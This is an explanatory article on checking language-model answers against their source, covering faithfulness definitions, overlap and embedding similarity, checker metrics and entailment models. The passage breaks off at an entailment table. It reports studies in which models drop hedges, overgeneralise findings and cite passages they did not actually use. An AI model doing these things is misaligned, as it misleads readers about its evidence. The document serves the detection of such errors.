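# Checking language-model answers against their source text: similarity scores, entailment models and LLM judges

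## What it means for a source to support an answer

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask it to work from a text they supply, for example to summarise a report or answer a customer's question from a help page. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages and the model answers from those. In all these uses, the text behind the answer is the source, and the reader expects the answer to be based on it. But a model may get a figure wrong or fill a gap with something from its training (its parametric knowledge), and the faulty sentence reads as smoothly as the correct ones. This is commonly called hallucination, a word that covers several different failures.

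In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and judged about 15% of them unfaithful to the source document. The share was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

A post-hoc checker looks for such failures by comparing the finished answer with the source, and it returns a verdict or a score. It uses no information about the computation that produced the answer, so it works on any model, including one that a company offers only through an API. Other methods use signals from the model while it writes, such as the probability of each word.

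### A museum notice and four answers

Suppose the source is this notice:

> The museum opened in 1987. It closes on Mondays. Adult tickets cost €12. Children under 6 enter free.

Here are four answers a model might give.

| | Answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Grown-ups pay twelve euros" | Paraphrase |
| B | "Adult tickets cost €21" | Contradiction |
| C | "Adult tickets cost €12 and can be booked online" | Unsupported addition, in the second half |
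| D | "Two adults and a four-year-old pay €24" | Valid inference |

Answer A shares almost no words with the notice but means the same thing. Answer B repeats the notice almost exactly, but conflicts with it because two digits are swapped. The notice supports the first half of C. The second half may well be true, but the notice neither states nor rules out online booking. The figure in D doesn't appear in the notice, but it follows from the prices given there, because two adults are charged €12 each and one child under 6 is free.

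An answer is faithful when the source supports it, so A and D are faithful and B and C are not. One unsupported clause makes C unfaithful as a whole, at least under the strict rule in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which counts an output as attributable only if the source supports all of it.

The distinction between B's kind of error and C's goes back to work on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material the document lacks. These terms classify errors by where the wrong material came from, while "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" classify them by how the statement relates to the source. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore also be a contradiction.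 For example, "Adult tickets cost €15" adds a number that isn't in the notice and also contradicts the notice. Test sets use other names as well. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how such test sets differ, match "conflict" and "baseless information" in one set with "contradictory" and "unverifiable" in another, but warn that the matches are only rough.

### Faithful and factual

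A statement is factual when it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. A faithful statement may not be factual, and vice versa. If the museum raised its price to €14 last month and nobody updated the notice, "Adult tickets cost €12" is faithful but false. If the museum does sell tickets online, the second half of C is factual but unfaithful. Even B could be factual if the museum has raised its prices steeply. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be accurate, but the reference text does not contain it.

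The basic reason to count a true addition as an error is that a checker that has only the notice cannot tell a true claim about online booking from an invented one, and neither can a reader who goes back to the notice to verify it. This strict standard is open to question, since a visitor who wants to book would be glad of C. FaithBench, an earlier test set for summaries, labels additions "benign" if general knowledge supports them and a reader would welcome them. Ding and colleagues object that this label is too vague to apply consistently, and they list sentences that FaithBench's annotators got wrong.

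### How strong the support has to be

The strictest common standard is entailment: anyone who accepts the source must accept the answer. Ding and colleagues turn it into a scheme of labels. Write *D* for the source document, *s* for a sentence of the answer, *E* for knowledge of the world outside the document (knowledge of the language does not count), and ⊨ for "entails". Then *s* is

- explicitly supported if *D* ⊨ *s* and every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*;
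- implicitly supported if *D* ⊨ *s* without such a match;
- contradicting if *D* ⊨ not-*s*;
- "out-dependent" if *D* alone does not entail *s* but *D* and *E* together do;
- fabricated if *D* entails neither *s* nor not-*s*, and adding *E* does not yield *s* either.

The source explicitly supports answer A, implicitly supports answer D, and contradicts answer B. Answer C is fabricated if there is no evidence anywhere of online booking, and out-dependent if the museum has a booking page. Choosing between these two faithfulness labels therefore requires information from outside the source, and the annotators had to search the web and cite an address before they could use the out-dependent label.

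Rashkin and colleagues prefer a test that ordinary speakers can apply. A statement passes if a generic hearer would agree with it, at a chosen level of confidence, when "According to the source" is put in front of it. The statement must first make sense by itself. If someone asks what adults pay and the model replies "€12", the full sentence to test is "An adult ticket to the museum costs €12". The result can also depend on when the statement is made, so "The museum opened 39 years ago" passes in 2026 but fails in 2027.

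Some projects use a weaker standard. The annotator instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) say that a set of sentences supports a claim if it gives more reason to believe the claim, all else equal. By that standard the notice supports "The museum is open on Sundays", though it does not entail it, because a notice that lists Monday as a closing day would probably list Sunday too if the museum were closed then. The prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for finding disagreement between documents, applies the label "supports" when a document backs any part of a claim, so all of answer C would pass. A rate of "supported" answers therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

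### Cases where the rule is hard to apply

Some claims follow from a source only if the reader has background knowledge. "The museum opened two years before the fall of the Berlin Wall" follows from the notice for anyone who knows when the wall fell. Ding and colleagues give the example of a golf article reporting that Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, where the summary credited him with six Masters titles. A reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would accept this as a paraphrase, but other readers would find it unsupported. About 9% of the sentences in their study were "out-dependent", meaning that checking them required outside knowledge, and 15% were plainly unfaithful. Counting the out-dependent sentences as errors would therefore raise the measured error rate by more than half.

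Even simple sums depend on assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader still has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. Answer D also depends on an assumption, because the notice does not rule out a €20 family ticket, which would make the answer wrong. Most people would accept D anyway because a price notice would mention such a ticket, but that inference relies on a judgement about how people write notices as well as on logic.

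A source can support a rounded number if readers don't expect an exact one. If the source says that a museum opened in 1987 and charges adults €12, it supports "The museum opened in the late 1980s" but not "Adult tickets cost €10", because people expect a ticket price to be exact. In *TabVer*, Aly and Vlachos (2024) use a term from linguistics, the pragmatic halo, for the range of values that a number can stand for in a given setting. In their example, a footballer is said to have scored a hundred goals when the record shows 101. The record supports that claim in a social media post but refutes it in a scientific article. If the record showed 100 goals and the claim said 101, the claim would look like a mistake, because people don't round to 101.

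Projects set their own rules for how closely the numbers in an answer must match the source. The annotation guidelines of FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset that Aly and Vlachos use, treat any mismatch as a refutation unless the claim contains a word like "about". The checking prompt in *KAHAN* (2025), a system for writing up financial data, accepts $100.5 for $100.54. A subtler problem arises when an answer calculates with rounded figures. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests the claims of research papers, found a reported gain of 21.8 points, the difference between 79.1 and 57.3. Each of those figures could be off by up to 0.05 because of rounding, and the difference by up to 0.1, so the last digit of the gain may be wrong. The test recorded such claims as inconclusive, although they agreed with every printed number.

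**An answer can overstate its source by dropping a hedge.** If the notice had read "The museum may close on Mondays", the answer "It closes on Mondays" would do this. Models often make this mistake. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. One report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of the scan, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Averaged over the tasks, the models changed the expressed certainty in 30% to 49% of cases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. These rates are uncertain, because another model did the scoring and human annotators agreed only weakly on what counts as a change.

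Similarly, an answer can state a claim more broadly than its source does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The most common error was turning a finding about a stated number of people into a general statement about a whole category. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely overall.

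"It closes on Mondays" entails "It may close on Mondays", but the reverse does not hold. Ding and colleagues accordingly let an answer be less certain than its source and treat a more certain one as fabricated. Belem and colleagues count a shift in either direction as distortion. Under the first rule, "Adult tickets probably cost €12" passes, though it introduces doubt that the notice gives no reason for. This matters little for a price, but a doctor reading a summary of a scan needs it to keep the original degree of certainty.

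A source can contradict itself. If the notice had a fifth sentence, "Adults pay €14," it would both support and contradict €12. The formal definition doesn't help here, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every sentence. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from their data, but real collections contain contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia. An automatic tool flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with other Wikipedia content, and human reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, since the tool can miss conflicts.

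One remedy is to give conflicting evidence its own verdict. Annotators in *VeriTrail* (2025) could choose "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution" for claims about as likely to be supported as refuted, and had to distinguish it from "insufficient evidence". *ConflictScore* labels each document separately, so that conflicts between documents stay visible. With the altered notice, an answer that reports both prices does best under any of these rules.

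### What "supported" leaves open

Support is a relation between an answer and its source, so even a perfect checker of support could not establish that the source is right. If the source is wrong or out of date, an answer faithful to it will be too. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures. This limit matters in practice for systems that choose their own sources from the web. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such systems on everyday search tasks and warns that they can produce seemingly well-supported answers from questionable evidence.

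The source may also lack the information needed to answer the question. If a user asks what a student pays and the notice has no student price, "Adult tickets cost €12" is faithful to the notice but doesn't help. *Sufficient Context* (2024) considers separately whether the retrieved text is enough to infer the answer.

Omissions are harder to detect, because a checker that goes through the statements in an answer can't examine one that is missing. Suppose a couple asks what it will cost to bring their four-year-old next Monday, and the model gives answer D. Every part of it follows from the notice, but it leaves out that the venue is closed that day. Rashkin and colleagues try to catch this by treating an answer as not fully attributable if it misrepresents its source by leaving out important context. Han and colleagues score completeness separately from accuracy, so a list of ten films that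 omits some of the directors the user asked for gets half marks for following instructions, however accurate the rest is.

Support also does not show that the model used the source. A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write this without using a retrieved page, and then cite a page that agrees. Its text would be identical to that of a model that used the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserve "faithful" for citations to a document that influenced the statement, a second sense of the word that causes some confusion. They found that up to 57% of citations failed that test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pasted four words of a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation then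 moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, although the passage that supported the claim was still there. A checker that has only the text can assess whether a cited passage supports the claim, but not whether the model used that passage.

### Counting a checker's errors

Researchers measure a checker by running it on answers that people have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, then counting its correct and incorrect judgements. The counts below are invented.

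| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If a checker flags 80 of 100 unfaithful answers and 45 of 900 faithful ones, its recall, or coverage, is 80%, the share of unfaithful answers that it flags. Its false positive rate is 5%, the share of faithful answers that it flags. Its precision is the share of all flagged answers that are unfaithful, which is 80 of 125, or 64%.

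F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which here comes to 71%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a checker needs both to be high to get a good F1. When Ding and colleagues prompted the model DeepSeek-V3 to act as a checker, its flags were right 90.1% of the time, but it caught only 21.3% of the unfaithful sentences. Its F1 was 34.5%, whereas the plain average of the two numbers is about 56%.

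Simple accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can overrate a poor checker. One that never flags anything would score 90% on the answers in the table above. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with the share of faithful answers that the checker passes. The checker that never flags anything then scores 50%, and the one in the table scores 87.5%.

Precision and F1 also depend on how often errors occur. If the same checker, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, is given 1,000 answers of which only 20 are unfaithful, it flags 16 of those and 49 of the 980 faithful ones. Its precision drops from 64% to about 25%, and its F1 from 71% to 38%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors therefore overstates the checker's precision on a system that seldom makes them. The results also depend on whether answers or claims are counted, since answer C is either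 one unfaithful answer or one faithful claim and one unfaithful claim.

Many checkers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a checker's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfaithful answer scores as more suspect than a random faithful one, with ties counting half. Suppose a checker gives the museum answers these suspicion scores: B 0.9, D 0.6, C 0.4, A 0.1. Pairing each unfaithful answer (B and C) with each faithful one (A and D) gives four pairs. The checker orders three of them correctly (B above D, B above A, C above A) and one wrongly (C below D), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

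AUROC compares pairs of answers, so unlike precision, it does not change when unfaithful answers become rarer. It also does not give the user a threshold. On the museum scores, a threshold of 0.5 flags the correct sum in D and misses the invented booking service in C. Lowering it to 0.3 catches C but still flags D.

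## Semantic similarity between answer and source

The simplest post-hoc checkers measure how similar the answer is to the source and flag the answer if the similarity is too low. This approach assumes that an answer that keeps to its source will resemble it, and that an invented statement will stand out. The measures have become more refined, from counting shared words to comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), but they all depend on that assumption.

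### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source. These are the counts for the four museum answers, with "adult" and "adults" counted as different words.

| | Answer | Faithful? | Words | Also in the notice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Grown-ups pay twelve euros" | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | "Adult tickets cost €21" | No | 4 | 3 | 75% |
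| C | "Adult tickets cost €12 and can be booked online" | No | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| D | "Two adults and a four-year-old pay €24" | Yes | 7 | 0 | 0% |

This ranking is backwards because both unfaithful answers share more words with the notice than either faithful one. A checker that flags low overlap therefore has an AUROC of 0 here, the worst possible. We can't tell from four invented examples how often this happens, but any measure that only counts shared words can give a faithful paraphrase a low score and an answer with swapped digits a high one.

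Researchers originally developed overlap measures to compare a machine's output with a version written by a person. BLEU, a standard measure for machine translation, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences occur in the human version. ROUGE, which is common in work on summaries, mainly counts how many of the human version's words and sequences occur in the output. Either can check faithfulness if the source replaces the human version. BLEU's direction suits this better, because a short answer needn't repeat the whole source. But counting longer sequences doesn't correct the result in the museum example, where two of B's three word pairs occur in the notice and none of A's do.

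### Matching words by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. Their method gives every token (a word or piece of a word) its own embedding, which also reflects the words around it. It then pairs each token of the answer with the most similar token of the source and averages the similarities. If the answer has *m* tokens with embeddings *a*₁ … *a*ₘ, and the source has tokens with embeddings *s*ᵢ, all scaled to length 1, the score is

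*P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*s*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)

This is the precision version. The recall version starts from the source's tokens instead, and F1 combines the two. Precision is the natural choice for checking an answer against its source. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness measures, used precision because it did better in early trials.

The method addresses the problem with paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score against this sentence than "consumers prefer imported cars", because BLEU counts only identical words. With embeddings, "consumers" can match "people" and "imported" can match "foreign". Answer A would likewise get some credit for "pay" and "twelve".

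It helps much less with wrong details. Suppose, using invented similarities, that three of B's words match the notice perfectly and "€21" has a similarity of 0.9 to "€12", while A's four words each have a best match of 0.8. B then scores 0.975 and A scores 0.8, so A still ranks below B. Averaging makes this worse in longer answers. In a 20-token answer, one wrong token with a similarity of 0.8 to its best match lowers the score by only 0.01.

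Zhang and colleagues tested whether their measure, BERTScore, could tell real paraphrases from pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's AUROC was 0.69 and BLEU's was 0.53, close to guessing. On ordinary pairs of questions, they had scored 0.76 and 0.71. So taking account of context helps with word order, but BERTScore still rates many swapped pairs as highly as real paraphrases.

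Raw BERTScore values also tend to fall within a narrow range, even for unrelated texts. Rescaling widens this range by replacing each score with (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.4. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't make a checker more accurate.

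### One embedding for a whole passage

Most similarity checkers in RAG systems use a single embedding for each passage or sentence. They compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by their cosine,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*)/(‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A source often consists of several passages, of which only one needs to support the answer. The usual suspicion score is therefore 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any passage. If an answer has cosines of 0.82, 0.55 and 0.40 with three passages, its score is 0.18.

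Another version works sentence by sentence. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) takes each answer sentence's highest similarity to any source sentence and averages these values into a "groundedness" score. The average can hide a single low-scoring sentence. For example, nine sentences at 0.9 and one at 0.3 still average 0.84. The method therefore also identifies the sentence with the lowest similarity.

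The meaning of a cosine score depends on how the embedding model was trained. Training usually moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that "related" here means similar in topic, vocabulary and phrasing, whether or not the texts are true. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both fitting kinds of reply to a question about the capital of Australia, and Marín predicts that their positions relative to the question will be practically indistinguishable.

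### Why no threshold on cosine can define support

The case against cosine as a definition of support has four premises:

1. Support runs one way: a source can support an answer that would not support the source.
2. Cosine is symmetric, since cos(*u*, *v*) = cos(*v*, *u*).
3. Support can depend on a single digit or the word "not".
4. Cosine mostly tracks topic, so such a small change may hardly affect it.

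No cosine similarity threshold can separate all faithful answers from all unfaithful ones, because swapping the source and the answer doesn't change the cosine but can change whether the source supports the answer. For example, the source "The museum closes on Mondays and charges adults €12" supports the answer "The museum closes on Mondays". If the two texts are swapped, the source no longer supports the answer, because it doesn't mention the price. Any threshold that accepts the first answer also accepts the second, since both get the same score.

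Not all similarity measures are symmetric. Some embedding models encode questions and documents differently, and the precision version of BERTScore gives different results when source and answer are swapped. But an asymmetric measure can still fail to show whether the source supports the answer. If the source is "The museum is not open on Mondays" and the answer is "The museum is open on Mondays", all six words of the answer occur in the source, so word overlap gives the answer a perfect score even though it contradicts the source.

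The symmetry of similarity scores is also not a problem when comparing two answers with each other, because whether they agree doesn't depend on their order. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) compares several answers that a model gives to the same question, on the theory that disagreement among them is a sign of hallucination. It found that cosine-style similarity worked about as well for this as an entailment model, which is slower.

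The other two premises matter more in practice, because a checker normally compares a short answer with a long source and never needs to check the source against the answer. There is fairly strong evidence that small changes barely move the cosine. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98, so the contradiction scored as the better match. That is only one pair, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

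*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?" the answers might be that an investor owns 20% and that she owns 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Results varied with the format: one model reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8, but the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%. The task is harder than checking a ticket price, since the model has to represent which number is larger as well as whether two numbers match. The results still suggest that embeddings are unreliable for telling €12 from €21.

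Embeddings may contain information that their cosine similarity doesn't reflect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed images and captions together. Adding "not" to a caption moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, but comparing the new embedding with an image's mostly lost the negation. If text embeddings behave the same way, a classifier trained on pairs of embeddings could detect errors that cosine misses. The argument above against cosine thresholds therefore doesn't rule out every use of embeddings.

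### Similarity as a statistical indicator

Semantic similarity is a poor definition of faithfulness, but low similarity could still be good evidence that an answer is unfaithful if models' errors usually take them away from the topic of the source. How often this happens would have to be measured, and the result may differ between models and tasks.

*TRUE* tested a range of measures on eleven human-labelled datasets, comparing each text with its source. Averaged over nine of the datasets, AUROC was 0.64 for word overlap, 0.71 for BERTScore and 0.82 for a model trained to recognise entailment. Similarity was therefore somewhat informative on average, but clearly less so than entailment.

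The scores behind these averages vary widely by dataset. Word overlap ranged from 0.46 on one set of news summaries, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.86 on BEGIN, a set of replies in conversations about Wikipedia passages. BERTScore ranged from 0.50 on another set of summaries to 0.88 on BEGIN, where it beat the entailment model. It did so well there because BEGIN's faithful and unfaithful replies differ unusually strongly in how many words they share with the source. Much of that difference probably arises because the unfaithful replies include off-topic and generic ones.

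In *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, Ye, Simpson and Santos-Rodriguez (2024) argue that similarity measures have a poor reputation partly because people compared summaries with the wrong text, or in units of the wrong size. Comparing whole summary sentences with source sentences outperformed BERTScore and was competitive with existing entailment-based measures, without extra training. It was particularly good at recognising correct summaries. They recommend combining it with other techniques, because each detects different errors.

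Results were less encouraging in a test closer to everyday RAG use. HKU SPACE's *Detect hallucinations for RAG-based systems*, a republished tutorial by engineers at Amazon Web Services, tested cosine similarity and word overlap on a Wikipedia dataset and two synthetic ones. Cosine similarity had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.02, and word overlap had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.03. Both methods were usually right when they flagged an error, but they missed at least 97% of the errors. A different threshold would have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

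### Sinha's test at a fixed recall

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, fixed the recall in advance and measured the false positive rate that followed. The study used three suspicion scores, all of them higher for answers that look less faithful:

- 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any retrieved document;
- 1 minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence, according to an entailment model;
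- the share of the answer's content words that have no reasonably similar word in the source (a similarity of at least 0.3).

The main results use the plain average of the three.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate. The method starts with the scores of *n* answers known to be unfaithful, sorted from lowest to highest. If α is the share of unfaithful answers that may be missed, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)α, rounded to a whole number, and every answer that scores at least that high is flagged. With 600 answers and α = 5%, the threshold is around the 30th lowest score.

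The method needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. If a new unfaithful answer comes from the same population as the 600, its score is equally likely to take any of the 601 places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at the 30th score, the checker misses the answer only if it lands in one of the lowest 30 places, which has a probability of 30/601, or just under 5%. (Sinha's formula rounds up to the 31st, which makes it 5.2%. The difference is too small to affect the results.)

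The guarantee covers only recall. It doesn't limit how many faithful answers the checker flags, so a checker that flags every answer would meet it. It also no longer holds if new unfaithful answers differ from those used to set the threshold, for example after the company switches to a new model.

Sinha applied the method to four test sets, with about 600 unfaithful answers to set the threshold on each of the two larger ones.

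| Test set | Unfaithful answers | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six models in answers, summaries and descriptions of data | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors by GPT-3 in short biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

On the swapped answers, the scores completely separated unfaithful answers, which averaged 0.49, from faithful ones, which averaged 0.11. On HaluEval, unfaithful answers averaged 0.33 and faithful ones 0.30, and the checker flagged every faithful answer. Each of the three scores, when used alone, had a false positive rate of 98% to 100% on HaluEval. Replacing the embedding model with a larger one from OpenAI made no difference.

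Sinha also tested an LLM judge on HaluEval answers, prompting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a one-word verdict on whether each response was faithful to the document. It flagged 7% of faithful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%, though an appendix gives the figure as 11%. Sinha concludes that the task can be solved by reasoning, but that the information it requires is not available in embeddings. Sinha calls this the "semantic illusion", in which a wrong answer can score well on similarity because it stays close to the source in everything except the facts.

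### What the false positive rates show

The threshold was set to catch 95% of unfaithful answers. If the scores were random, such a threshold would also flag about 95% of faithful answers. The 100% false positive rate on HaluEval is therefore only slightly worse than guessing, and the 88% rate on RAGTruth is slightly better.

Even that small advantage on RAGTruth is uncertain, because the test included only 65 faithful answers. The checker wrongly flagged 57 of them, and a useless score would have flagged about 61. The 95% confidence interval for the share flagged runs from 77% to 94.5%, and its upper end equals the recall. WikiBio's 50% is far better than guessing, but it is calculated from at most about 19 faithful texts, because about 92% of the 238 texts are unfaithful.

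On HaluEval, cosine similarity alone had a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 100%, so the answers most similar to their source were all unfaithful. The combined score had a lower recall of 81% and still flagged 90% of faithful answers. Answer length may explain this. Many correct answers in HaluEval are bare names, such as "U.S. Highway 60", and the wrong ones may be a few words longer, which would give them more room to repeat the topic of the passage. Correct answers still score slightly higher on average. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the averages and spreads that Sinha reports, the AUROC would be about 0.56.

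The judge and the similarity scores are hard to compare directly because they were measured at different recall levels. The judge caught only 67% of unfaithful answers, while the similarity scores had to catch about 95%. Sinha recognises the problem and estimates that at 67% recall the similarity checker would flag about 78% of faithful answers. The judge flagged only 7%, so it is still far better at that recall.

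But this judge returns a single word, so a user who needs to catch 95% of errors has no threshold to lower. Without more information, the only way to raise its recall is to flag a random share of the answers it passed. Going from 67% to 95% would mean flagging about 85% of those answers, which would raise the false positive rate to about 86%, close to the similarity checker's rate on RAGTruth. A judge that gave graded scores might do much better, but the study did not include one.

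The part of HaluEval that the study used contains errors ChatGPT was prompted to write, not real hallucinations as Sinha says. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, told ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and write a wrong answer that sounds plausible. They collected two wrong answers to each question, then had ChatGPT choose the more plausible one, which selected for errors that are hard to spot. HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people checked for errors, but those don't come in pairs of right and wrong answers like the ones Sinha describes. Both the most dramatic result (100%) and the judge's success (7%) come from the prompted errors, so the study never tested its judge on natural errors.

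Other results on HaluEval also suggest that the problem isn't embeddings in general. Marín used the same embedding model as Sinha but scored answers by the ratio of two angles, one between answer and question and the other between answer and source. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.82. With another embedding model, the cosine between question and answer reached 0.94 without using the source. The embeddings evidently contained a signal that Sinha's score missed. However, Marín thinks that such high results on HaluEval mostly reflect traces of the instruction to write something false, and detecting those traces doesn't measure whether the source supports the answer.

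Unfaithful texts scored higher than faithful ones on both datasets, by a wider margin on WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) than on HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). The paper mistakenly reports that the score direction is "reversed" on WikiBio compared with HaluEval, citing the higher scores of unfaithful texts on WikiBio.

Sinha uses the supposed reversal to support a broader theory that similarity checkers will get worse as models improve. In this theory, older models such as GPT-3 make gross errors that move away from the source, while newer ones make subtle errors that stay close to it. Sinha also found some support for this by reading 30 examples from each set. Of the errors on WikiBio, 73% were invented biographical facts, whereas 87% of those on HaluEval were subtle rewordings or inferences. But ChatGPT had been told to write plausible errors and GPT-3 had not, so the comparison can't separate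 the effect of a better model from that of the instruction. On RAGTruth, where no one asked for errors, the false positive rate was 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral. These differences are smaller than the theory would predict.

The RAGTruth result is the most relevant one for someone running a RAG system, because the errors are natural and come from several models. It suggests that a similarity checker would have to flag most of the good answers to catch nearly all the errors. Judges do better on the same data. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detection methods, reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, across RAGTruth's three kinds of task. A small open model trained on labelled answers reached 0.92 to 0.94. AUROC avoids the problem of unequal recall, and these figures support Sinha's view that the errors are detectable.

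### Where similarity remains useful

Similarity works well when the likely error is an answer about something else. The swapped answers in Sinha's study are of this kind, and the checker caught 96% of them with no false alarms. Such answers can arise when a software fault attaches the wrong document or when a model ignores its source and changes the subject. The Amazon engineers therefore suggest using word overlap to filter out the most obvious errors and an LLM judge to check the rest. The filter can save some calls to the judge, but an answer that passes it, as Answer B would, still needs checking.

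Similarity is also useful for finding the source passage to check an answer against. A contradiction normally has the same topic as the sentence it contradicts, so cosine can help find that sentence even though it can't reliably detect the contradiction. For answer B, the closest sentence in the notice is very likely "Adult tickets cost €12", which shows that B is wrong. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) uses cosine in this way for summaries of long documents. For each summary sentence, it finds the three most similar parts of the source, scores the sentence against each using a measure other than cosine, and keeps the highest score. *SIFiD* (2024) offers cosine as one way to select the document sentences relevant to a summary before a language model checks the summary.

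The search can still fail when support is spread over several sentences. Answer D depends on both the adult price and the rule that children under 6 enter free. Even if the search finds both, a checker that scores the answer against each sentence separately will rate neither as supporting it.

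## Entailment models and checkers trained for the task

An entailment model processes the source and the answer together, while an embedding model encodes them separately. The entailment model can therefore compare "€21" in one text directly with "€12" in the other, and swapping the texts can change the result.

Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI, and train models for it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. For each new pair the model returns three probabilities, which add up to 1:

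- entailed: the premise supports the hypothesis;
- contradicted: the premise conflicts with it;
- neutral: the premise does neither.

When the premise comes from the source and the hypothesis from the answer, these labels match faithful statements, contradictions and unsupported additions.

### From sentence pairs to a verdict

A checker usually cuts the source into passages or sentences and pairs each one with each sentence of the answer. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that passage *i* entails answer sentence *j*, the usual score for the whole answer is

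score = minⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Each answer sentence gets the score of the passage that supports it best, since one supporting passage is enough. The answer gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, since one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful.

Each of the four museum answers is a single sentence, so only the first step matters. The probabilities below are invented but realistic.

| Sentence of the notice | A: "Grown-ups pay twelve euros" | B: "Adult tickets cost €21" | C: "Adult tickets cost €12 and can be booked online" | D: "Two adults and a four-year-old pay €24" |
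|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1987. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| It closes on Mondays. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Adult tickets cost €12. | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Children under 6 enter free. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Best | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

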